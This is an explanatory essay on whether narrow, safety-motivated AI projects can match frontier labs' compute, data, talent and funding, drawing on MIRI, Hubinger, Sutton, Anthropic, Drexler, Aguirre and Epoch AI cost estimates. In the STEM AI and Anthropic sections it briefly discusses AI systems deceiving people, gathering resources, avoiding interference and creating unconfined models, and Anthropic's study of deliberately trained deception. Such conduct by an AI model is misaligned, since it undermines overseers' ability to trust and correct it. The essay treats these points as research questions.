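# Can a narrow, safety-motivated AI project match the compute, data and talent of commercial frontier labs?

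## What a narrow safety-motivated project is and what it would have to match

A narrow AI project tries to build an AI system for one task or field, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or finding flaws in software. Most narrow projects exist because somebody wants the task done. A few people have proposed them because they worry that general AI systems, able to do most of the mental work that people do, could escape human control. They hope that a limited system could bring some large benefit or protection with less of that danger. Such a project would operate alongside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Commercial frontier labs spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Whether a narrow project could get enough computing power, data, people and money alongside these labs depends on what counts as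 enough, and the proposals differ on that.

### A system with only the abilities it needs

One early version of the idea came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of AI smarter than people. In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) started with a good long-run future and worked backwards through the steps most likely to lead to it. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to work out what it wanted. To reach that stability, it would need some new technology to end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough was for developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broad in its abilities as a person, and use it for a small set of science and engineering tasks.

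Most later discussion of limited systems stems from the sixth step in this chain. MIRI argued that developers should build an AGI with only the minimum capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. It expected alignment (getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers intend) to be very hard, and every further capability to make it harder.

MIRI's phrase for the result, "minimal aligned AGI", misled some readers, who took it as "minimally aligned AGI" and concluded that the institute was recommending a quick, weak system with as little safety work as possible. "Minimal" refers to the system's capabilities. In a correction added to the page, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that developers should limit those capabilities and also over-engineer the system for safety. A developer would therefore save resources on capabilities but not on safety.

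The system MIRI had in mind was also narrow only in its use, with general intelligence applied to a short list of jobs. Earlier that year, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) had listed "task-directed AGI" among the topics the institute planned to write about, along with methods for limiting the scope of such a system's problem-solving. The 2017 strategy therefore does not support the idea that a system without general abilities would be enough. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger.

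The strategy gave little detail on resources. Its seventh step called for a project with a technological edge, and the conditions for such a project included tight security, trustworthy leadership, heavy priority for alignment and "requisite resource levels". The project's lead over others had to be large enough to let it spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions. It also did not estimate what such a project would cost. It thought AGI might come from anything between a small Silicon Valley startup and a large multinational collaboration, depending partly on how much capital early systems needed. MIRI was not proposing to run the project itself. Its 2017 budget was about $1.9 million, and it did research to help other developers choose designs that would be easier to understand and align.

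In 2023 MIRI shifted its main work to policy and communications because it had little hope left that alignment research would succeed in time. Its new goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In *The Problem*, MIRI's later introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) likewise look to an aggressive policy response to avert catastrophe.

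### STEM AI and two kinds of competitiveness

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a proposal that is narrow in a more literal sense. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what happens inside a model) to check that it was not working on anything outside those subjects.

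The restriction is meant to keep the system ignorant of people. Deceiving someone requires some understanding of what they believe and how they will react, so a model that has never learned this should be much worse at deception. Hubinger also suspected that a system that models agents, such as humans, is more likely to become an agent itself, acting in the world to pursue goals.

Hubinger did not think this made STEM AI safe by construction. The most capable STEM systems possible would probably still be at odds with humans, because almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid interference. A model confined to STEM could also create other models that were not confined to it. The hope was only that the absence of human modelling would make the remaining safety checks easier.

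General models get much of their ability from human writing, which contains a great deal of information about people. A developer who takes Hubinger's safety rationale seriously has to do without most of that writing and any existing model trained on it. A team that adapts a general model to chemistry may end up with a useful and fairly narrow tool, but the team can no longer argue that the tool is safe because it lacks information about humans.

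Hubinger judged all eleven proposals on competitiveness as well as safety, and split competitiveness in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a given method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the things people want advanced AI for.

Hubinger left both questions open for STEM AI. Training competitiveness would depend on how hard scientific problems were for machine learning, compared with language or robotics. By 2020, machine learning had made real progress on proving theorems and predicting how proteins fold, but nobody knew how well those techniques would scale to harder problems. Protein structure prediction has gone well since. Bensinger and colleagues give two examples of fields where AI spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals before far surpassing them, and protein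 structure is one (board games are the other). That is encouraging for one task, but how quickly AI passed human experts is weak evidence of how many resources the method needs compared with a general one.

Hubinger saw performance competitiveness as one of the proposal's biggest sticking points, since a system that does only science cannot do most of the jobs people want AI for. But it might not have to, because advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything other forms of advanced AI would bring. Someone who wants AI to cure diseases may also be content with a system that helps cure diseases. Scientific gains that large might even give the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that no rival could contest, and so allow careful work on broader systems.

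Hubinger took seriously the objection that STEM AI cannot help align the next advanced AI, as many people hope the first one will. Its safety comes from not modelling humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. It could therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building dangerous AI, without advancing alignment. Hubinger suggested using the system for applications that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (reproducing a brain's workings in software), but was unsure whether that was possible or would help.

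Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness also assumes that the team has a lead to protect. A new narrow project would have no lead over the frontier labs in general AI, but it might have one in its own field, or its purpose might not require one.

### Compute, data, talent and money

Narrow projects and frontier labs both need compute, data, talent and money. Compute is the computing work that goes into developing or running a model. It is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), chips or dollars, and these figures are easy to confuse. A published figure often covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, and excludes earlier experiments. A narrow project usually needs specialised data, meaning examples, measurements or feedback from the field in which its system must work. Talent means researchers and engineers. Money can buy much of the other three, but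 it can't buy measurements that nobody has taken yet. Projects also sometimes get compute without buying it. In July 2026 LawZero (2026), a safety nonprofit in Montreal, announced a gift of computing resources from the chip maker Nvidia.

A few machine learning terms help explain how these resources turn into ability. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts missing or upcoming pieces of an enormous body of data, often text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. This stage is expensive and gives the model broad ability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples to fit the model to a particular use, and usually costs far less. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring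 behaviour more likely. This works best where scoring is cheap and reliable, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and much less well where scoring requires a drug trial.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate it, along with A, B, α and β, from a series of smaller training runs. Compute grows roughly with N times D. The exponents are well below one, so returns diminish. Suppose that the error above the floor falls with compute raised to the power 0.1. Ten times the compute then removes only about a fifth of it.

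A rival with ten times the compute has only a fifth less error, which helps a small project stay close, but the project would need ten times its own compute to close that gap. The formula also predicts only average error on the kind of data in the training set. It does not predict when a model becomes good enough to design a working drug, which somebody has to find out by testing.

### Three meanings of "match"

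For a narrow project, matching a frontier lab could mean any of three things. It could mean having as large a total budget, or putting as much as the lab does into the task in question. It could also mean having enough to reach the level of ability the project's purpose requires in time to be useful, regardless of what the lab spends.

Suppose a frontier lab spends $40 billion a year, of which 2 percent, or $800 million, goes to designing antiviral drugs. A narrow project spends $300 million a year on antivirals alone. It has four years to build a system that can design a drug against any virus in one known family, and the work will cost $750 million in total. The lab's total budget is more than 130 times the project's, and its antiviral budget is nearly three times as large. The real gap on antivirals may be wider, because some of the lab's other $39.2 billion will probably help too, through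 transfer, the improvement on one task that comes from training on others. Yet the project reaches its goal in two and a half years, eighteen months before its deadline.

The result is only as reliable as the assumed cost and deadline. If the system actually costs $1.5 billion, the project needs five years and misses the deadline. If the deadline is two years away, the project will have spent $600 million by then without finishing.

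The example also assumes a fixed requirement, meaning a level of ability that is enough no matter what rivals can do. A known family of viruses does not become harder to treat when a frontier lab releases a better model. In software security, the requirement is relative if attackers can use the newest general models to look for flaws. A defensive system then has to find those flaws first, so the standard rises with every release, and the project has to keep matching its rivals on that task for as long as the contest lasts. A fixed requirement can also become relative, as it does in defence against viruses once people use AI to design them.

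MIRI's strategy contained both kinds of requirement. The bare minimum of capabilities in its sixth step reads as a fixed requirement, but it may rise as other people's AI systems improve, because the technology has to stop those people from building dangerous AI. The technological edge in the seventh step is a relative requirement, because the project's lead determines how much time it has for safety work.

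### Four imperfect test cases

The ideal evidence would be a narrow project that its founders had chosen for safety and that did not depend on selling a broad product such as a general chatbot. The four projects in the table come close in different ways. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, describes itself as having "one goal and one product". FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that the company had released no model by November 25, 2026. LawZero is building a "Scientist AI" meant to understand the world and answer questions truthfully rather than act. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit without a product.

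None of the four has all three properties. Neither does the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit that works on formal definitions and mechanisms for safe AI in general. Five organisations are a small sample, and a project with all three may well exist outside it.

| Project | Narrow? | Chosen for safety? | Free of a broad product? | Main flaw as a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
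| AlphaFold | Yes | No, for science | Yes, though its parent company sells general AI | It had a rich parent's computers and staff |
| Safe Superintelligence | No, it aims at superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Its investors are backing a general system |
| LawZero | In part: it limits the system's power to act, not its subject matter | Yes | Yes | Its model has to understand the world broadly |
| Early OpenAI | No, it aimed at general AI | In part | Yes, at first | It later turned to commercial funding |

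## Three views on whether such a project can get enough resources

Few people have written directly about whether a narrow, safety-motivated project could get enough resources. The relevant arguments come from work on other questions, such as which research methods last, where safety research should happen and what governments should forbid. Some readers of this work conclude that a narrow project will fall behind the frontier labs even at its own task. Others think it can succeed despite falling behind in general ability, because its task needs so little of that ability. A third group expects the project to rely on what other people build, give or prohibit. One person can hold more than one view, for instance by thinking that a project could never keep up alone but could borrow enough from others to do its task.

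### It cannot keep up

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation had outperformed, by a large margin, methods that build in what human experts know about the problem. His general methods were search, in which a program works through many possibilities, and learning, in which it improves from data or experience.

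Sutton's explanation is that compute keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the compute they have now, and with fixed compute, expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others.

Sutton gave four examples:

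- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
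- In computer vision, researchers dropped hand-designed ideas about edges and shapes for neural networks that assume much less.

Each time, expert knowledge helped at first and then held the field back.

Sutton's argument is compatible with specialised AI, since all four winners were specialised systems. The 1997 chess program, for example, did not play Go. "General" in Sutton's essay describes the method, and a narrow project can use search and learning as freely as OpenAI can. If Sutton is right, a narrow project can't save money in the long run by having experts write down what they know instead of buying compute. But he accepts that expert knowledge always helps in the short term, so for a project with a four-year deadline and a fixed requirement, it may not matter if the approach stops improving later.

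Someone who thinks narrow projects can't keep up therefore needs more than *The Bitter Lesson*. No single author has set out the whole argument, but it would run roughly as follows:

1. Methods that can use more compute eventually beat methods that depend on expert knowledge, so a project cannot make up for missing compute with expertise in its field.
2. Training on many tasks improves performance on each of them, so a frontier lab gets better at the project's task even when it spends its money on something else.
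3. Broad products attract the revenue and investment that pay for the next, larger model, and a narrow product attracts much less.
4. The best researchers go where the compute is.
5. Therefore, frontier labs will overtake a narrow project at its own task, and the project will not catch up again.

The most direct recent support for the claims about compute and researchers comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, mainly Chinese firms and developers of open-weight models, can make up the difference through efficiency. There is some reason to think they can, since scarcity forces a lab to use compute efficiently, and a small lab can try an unusual algorithm that a richer one would not risk on an enormous training run.

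Epoch AI nevertheless expects the richer labs to find more of the improvements. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and labs already spend most of their compute on experiments. Some ideas help more at larger scale. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) all came from OpenAI and Google. Labs with more compute can also pay more, and probably already have the best researchers. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot offset a tenfold gap, though it says its evidence is limited and does not rule the possibility out.

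However, Epoch AI was writing about competition in broad ability. A company that cannot match OpenAI in general might still match it at one task. Epoch AI's conclusion applies to a narrow project only if ability at that task comes largely from the broad training that the project can't afford.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wants governments to stop the race to AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he writes that companies pursue AGI because they hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output by automating human labour. A system that only finds flaws in software offers investors nothing on that scale. It is less clear that broad products already pay for the next model. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that research costs were the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable,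 so investors were covering part of the cost in the hope of later income.

Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence disputes the emphasis on compute. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever* reports his argument that the industry now lacks ideas more than computing power. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. If he is right, a small lab with better ideas could compete, and Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion to try. But a year later the company had still released no model, and its success would not show that a narrow project can compete, because it isn't building a narrow system.

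The argument that a project can't keep up depends most on transfer. If broad training did nothing for the project's task, a lab's spending on chatbots and video would be irrelevant to antiviral drugs. Recall the invented lab that spends $40 billion a year, of which $800 million goes to antivirals, while a narrow project spends $300 million. Let t be the value of a dollar of the lab's other spending to its antiviral work, compared with a dollar spent on antivirals directly. The lab's effective antiviral budget, in billions of dollars, is

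0.8 + 39.2t

If t is zero, the lab has 2.7 times the project's budget. If t is 1 percent, it has about 4 times, and if t is 10 percent, nearly 16 times. The model is crude because returns diminish and t will differ from task to task. But it shows that two people who agree on every published spending figure can still disagree greatly about the gap if they assume different values of t.

The best evidence against this view would be a specialised system that general models failed to beat over several generations, even though the labs had tried and used far more compute. The evidence would be much weaker if the labs had never tried. It would also be weaker if the specialised system had started from a general model, because the project would have benefited from the same transfer.

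A project with a fixed requirement has not failed if the labs overtake it, though it may become unnecessary, which could be welcome.

### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Some people think a safety-motivated organisation should not be narrow or small at all. The best-known statement of this position is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which gives the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic believes that safety research, like other sciences, makes little progress without close contact with the thing under study. It grants that researchers might in principle do this work on small models, but doubts that they can in practice, for four main reasons:

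1. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level.
2. Some safety methods only work on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training under a set of written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge.
3. Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
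4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to show it.

Anthropic adds that using another company's model through an API, an interface that takes questions and returns answers, is not enough. Researchers need the model itself to study its inner workings or train it further, so Anthropic concluded that it had to develop its own.

The argument in *Core views* implies that a safety organisation has to keep pace with the frontier, though it does not rest on product revenue. *The Checklist*, a plan for safety work written from inside Anthropic, says that work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. The dangers it lists include failing to find enough compute and botching a major pretraining run.

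Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated work at the frontier can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. The company trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and at first chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

If Anthropic is right, a small project that wants to learn how to make frontier models safe will always be studying systems less capable than the ones it worries about. Open-weight models reduce this problem somewhat, since outsiders can now examine and retrain capable models without paying to create them. They still can't do that with a frontier lab's newest closed model.

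The implication is weaker for a narrow project because it aims to provide some benefit without building a near-human general system. The problems that arise only in such systems may never arise in its own. But if a safety method only works on large general models, a team with a small specialised model has to find another way to check its system. The team will also learn less about how to make general AI safe, which was Hubinger's worry about STEM AI.

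Anthropic itself planned to study deception and similar behaviour by deliberately training those traits into models too weak to do serious harm. This research is acceptable because the models are weak, and a project with modest compute could do it too.

### It does not need to keep up

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, K. Eric Drexler makes the fullest case that specialised systems can be enough. He proposed that advanced AI would look more like a large collection of services, each with its own task, than like the single agent described in much of the earlier writing, which could do everything and improve itself. Some of these services would develop new ones, and he argued that together they could do whatever a general agent could do.

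Drexler starts from the services people want from AI, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. None of these requires every ability that an AI could have. Drexler then gives several reasons to expect specialised systems to be efficient.

Developers who optimise a system for a bounded task will strip out effort spent on anything else. Transfer between tasks also has limits. Drexler pointed out that machine learning researchers had struggled to transfer skills even between similar video games. It seemed implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Drexler also observed that much specialised knowledge is only loosely connected. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering separately because these fields have little to do with one another day to day,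 and machines could do the same.

Aguirre's case for "Tool AI" is more recent and starts from safety. Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts. Tool AI is the AI that would still be allowed. It overlaps with narrow AI but also includes some broad systems, such as a knowledgeable system that answers questions but does not act.

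In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre points out that nuclear physics already has physicists, and medicine has biologists and chemists. An AI tool for these experts can rely on them for judgement and breadth, which directly affects its cost. Aguirre concedes that this route to curing diseases will take longer than a successful AGI would, but thinks the delay is worth accepting.

Applied to a narrow project's budget, the argument is:

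1. A useful service needs only some of the abilities that a general system has.
2. Training in unrelated fields adds little to how well a system performs that service.
3. Frontier labs spend most of their budgets on other abilities, on serving their users and on experiments with general models.
4. The project's purpose sets a fixed requirement, and human experts can supply part of what the system lacks.
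5. Therefore, a narrow project can reach the level it needs with a small fraction of a frontier lab's budget.

Neither Drexler nor Aguirre draws exactly this conclusion. Drexler was describing how a whole industry might organise itself, and part of what he describes gives large organisations an advantage. A developer pays to train a system once and can then copy it, so the training cost per copy falls as the number of copies grows. If training costs $100 million, the developer has to recover $100 from each of a million customers, or $100,000 from each of a thousand hospitals. Copies in use also send back experience, so a thousand self-driving cars gather a given amount of driving a thousand times faster than one car does. A narrow project with few users may therefore struggle to recover its training costs and gather enough experience, even if its task is cheap to train for.

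Part of Drexler's case is also out of date. In 2019 Drexler wrote that for AI systems generality was "a challenge, not a default". Single models now converse, translate and write software, and broad training is the usual way to build them. After GPT-4 arrived, Drexler returned to the subject in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which restates the idea of general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. The success of general models shows that one system can do many things well. But a narrow project would be unworkable only if each of those things required the whole system, and the success of general models doesn't establish that.

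The weakest point is the claim that unrelated training adds little. The advocates themselves supply the best counterexamples, and Drexler's is translation. A translation program has a very narrow job, turning text in one language into text in another. But to translate as well as a skilled human across every subject, it would need to understand people's motives, cultural references, sport and technical fields. Drexler used the example to show that a system can know a great deal and still stick safely to one task. The example also suggests that a project building a system with a narrow job may still need to budget for very broad and expensive training.

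Drexler noted that a self-driving system trained only on roads may respond badly to a child chasing a ball, because this is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. Aguirre likewise says that self-driving cars need extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable enough, although driving is nominally a narrow task. He expects many developers with a limited compute budget to compromise by spending perhaps half of it on general training and the rest on a narrow range of tasks. Such a project would still save money by skipping abilities it didn't need, but it would first have to pay for a fairly capable general model.

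Broad training also matters where examples of the task are scarce. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that some jobs offer too little data to train a system on them directly, so the system has to gain the ability from training on other tasks.

The strongest evidence against this second view would be a specialised system that stalls below the level its purpose requires, however much compute and data from its own field the team adds, and then passes that level after broad training. Evidence that broad training helps a little would not be enough, because a project with a fixed requirement does not need to exceed it.

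Whatever happens with transfer, the fourth premise is false for tasks with a relative requirement, such as software security.

### It can use what others make or give

Another response is to accept that a narrow project may need expensive things and deny that it has to pay for them. The argument has several independent parts:

1. Open-weight models, published methods and access to commercial models let a project use much of the general ability that others have paid to create.
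2. Adapting this ability to one task costs far less than creating it.
3. Governments, donors and companies will give money or compute to a project with a public purpose, even if investors would not.
4. Governments can limit the development of general AI while leaving room for narrow systems.
5. Therefore, a project can reach the level it needs without a frontier lab's income.

A project does not need all of these conditions to hold. A large enough grant would suffice without any new law, and a good enough open-weight model might make a large grant unnecessary.

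In the antiviral example, borrowing gives the project a share of the 39.2t that had seemed to belong to the lab alone. If broad training helps with drug design, a team that downloads a broadly trained model gets some of that benefit, though from an older or weaker model than the lab's best. So a person can agree that transfer is large and still think the project has a chance.

Epoch AI gives qualified support to the idea that a narrow project could compete with fewer resources. It doubts that copying other labs' innovations does much to close a tenfold resource gap, because rich labs can copy poor ones too. It expects more from distillation, which it guesses could narrow the gap several-fold and save much more for a company that cares only about specific narrow capabilities.

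Epoch AI judges all such methods by whether they help the poorer lab more than the richer one, since a ten-to-one gap stays the same if both benefit equally. That is the right test if the project has to keep up with richer labs. If it only has to meet a fixed requirement, a method that halves everyone's costs still helps, because the project then needs half as much money.

Aguirre proposes that the United States launch something like the Apollo space programme for controllable and secure AI. It could include a national effort to make software verifiably secure and a programme of scientific research with AI tools, run by the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Aguirre also suggests nonprofit AI developers, modelled on Mozilla's role in web browsers. Several of these are close to government-funded narrow projects, in the sense used here.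 But they are mostly proposals, and Aguirre says real examples of public-interest AI development are urgently needed. Nvidia's gift of computing resources to LawZero shows that a safety nonprofit can get some help in kind.

Regulation could do more than any grant to help a narrow project compete with commercial labs. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the compute used to train or run any AI system, enforced by law and by security features built into the chips. Aguirre thinks the caps would be enforceable because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. A safe harbour would protect developers of more limited systems from that liability.

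Such rules would help a narrow project by limiting how far the compute gap could grow and by making general systems riskier to own. Aguirre also points out that people can build capable systems from many smaller, more understandable parts, but that this may take more engineering than training one enormous network. A cap on compute would rule out training such a network and make the extra engineering worthwhile.

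The same rules would bring new rivals. Aguirre expects companies under a cap to put their resources into making smaller systems better and more specialised. A narrow project might then compete with Google for virologists and laboratory data. Founders who only wanted somebody to do the work safely should welcome this, but they should not expect hiring to get easier.

Aguirre's rules also conflict with borrowing. Users can usually remove an open model's safety measures, so Aguirre wants strong restrictions on which powerful systems developers may release for general use and modification. These restrictions might give a narrow project weaker general rivals, but also weaker models to build on. Borrowing can also conflict with a project's safety case, as it does for STEM AI.

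All of this depends on other people remaining willing, which the project does not control. Companies change their minds about open models. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called open-source AI the path forward in a July 2024 essay. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first and offer open versions "eventually". Baidu moved the other way and opened a model after the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with an open one.

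A project with a fixed requirement depends less on future model releases than it may seem. Nobody can take back a model the team has already downloaded, so a team with a good enough base model can finish its work even if no company ever releases another. A team competing with attackers, however, needs companies to keep releasing new models.

Several developments would count against this third view. The best open-weight models might fall steadily further behind the closed ones, or commercial labs might keep their strongest models to themselves and a few chosen customers. Donors and governments might pay for a first year of computing and then lose interest. Legislators might pass rules whose fixed costs fall hardest on small developers. None of these alone would refute the view, since a project could turn to another source of help, but the project would be in serious trouble if they happened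 together.

### What the disagreement turns on

The three views cannot be settled by asking which is right in general, because the answer depends on the task and on six more specific questions:

- How large is the gap? A project in a race needs to know this and whether the gap is growing. The useful figure is the lab's effective spending on the project's task, which nobody publishes.
- What does one task cost? If a task is cheap enough, a project with a fixed requirement can ignore the gap. Proteins, software flaws and driving may give very different answers.
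- Do the data exist? If nobody has made the necessary measurements, a frontier lab lacks them too.
- Who will work there? Some researchers will take lower pay for a purpose they believe in. They may be less willing to accept too little compute to test their ideas.
- Who will pay, and for how long? A single gift can cover a training run, but a relative requirement brings a new bill with each generation of rival models.
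- What can the project borrow? That depends on what others release, how well it suits the task and whether the project's safety case allows its use.

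## The compute gap today and how it is changing

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that this spending grows about fourfold a year. OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year from a larger base. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

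Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.86 billion in the third, but some of that increase came from higher prices, so its computing power probably grew less than its spending. The company blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

Counting chips avoids that problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) expresses each lab's compute as an equivalent number of H100s, a standard Nvidia data centre chip. It estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. It grew faster than OpenAI's spending because each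 new generation of chips does more work per dollar.

The labs have also reserved compute years in advance. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first. A small project would rent from many of the same companies and have much less bargaining power.

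Compute is still available to rent, since the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI also noted in May 2026 that the hourly price of a chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. The labs' growth can therefore reduce how much compute a project can rent on the same budget, even if the project doesn't compete with them for anything else.

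### Customers, experiments and final training runs

Frontier labs use compute for inference (running finished models to answer customers' requests) and for research and development (R&D), which covers running experiments and training the models they release. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two.

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, though it calls these figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports. Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer, spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025 and only $9 million on inference. A narrow project, like a company with few customers, could put nearly all its compute into building models.

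Most R&D compute does not go to final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Both Chinese companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. The dollar amounts in the last column follow from the other two columns.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs, approximate cost |
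|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated how many operations went into each released model and converted them into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

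Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for most training and less for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They drew values from these ranges 50,000 times to see how much the answer varied. They also matched each company's spending to models released a quarter later, since labs pay to develop a model before they release it.

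The results are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

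The final training run used a minority of R&D compute at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. The rest went to smaller trials, synthetic data (training examples that a model generates), basic research and unreleased models. A team has to do much of this work before it knows which final run is worth paying for.

Suppose a narrow project expects its final training run to cost $20 million. Its total R&D compute bill would be about $88 million at MiniMax's ratio and about $208 million at OpenAI's. A founder who has raised only $25 million to cover the run will probably run out of money before working out how to do it.

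These ratios are only a guide for a narrow project, because they describe whole companies that develop several models at once and do research for later ones. A team that builds one system by a well-known method might need fewer experiments. A company behind the frontier can also copy what has worked for others, although Denain and Wu found only weak evidence of this in their three cases. But a narrow project may be the first to train a large model on its kind of data, with no published method to copy.

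### What a smaller budget buys

Suppose a Canadian nonprofit such as LawZero had C$300 million for compute, and a private company such as Safe Superintelligence had $7 billion.

At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, C$300 million is about US$216 million. Anthropic spent $107 million a day on compute in the third quarter, so the nonprofit's money would cover two days. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 is $960 million a week, and at that rate the company's $7 billion would last a little over seven weeks. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year, C$300 million will cover only half a day a year after that quarter.

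Both sums would buy less compute than this, because the organisations also have to pay staff. But C$300 million is still a lot to spend on compute, though not for a frontier lab. At $2.25 an hour, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, it would rent about 11,000 H100s for a year. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $10 million at that price and 25 percent utilisation. The nonprofit could spend nine-tenths of its money on experiments and still afford two final training runs of that size.

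"Two days of Anthropic's spending" is a fair measure of how badly the nonprofit would lose a contest in general AI, but it is very little help in judging whether the nonprofit could build a good system for one task.

### The gap on a single task

As the antiviral example showed, comparing total budgets exaggerates the gap on any one task. OpenAI's figures allow a more realistic comparison. Its $50 billion for compute is 167 times the budget of a narrow project with $300 million a year for compute. If OpenAI again uses half its compute for inference, $25 billion is left for R&D, or 83 times the project's budget. If 2 percent of that goes to the project's task, OpenAI spends $500 million on it, which is less than twice what the project has.

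The 2 percent is also an invented figure, and any benefit to the task from the other $24.5 billion would widen the gap. The useful ratio is therefore between 1.7 and 83, and it may be close to 1.7 for a task that gains little from general ability.

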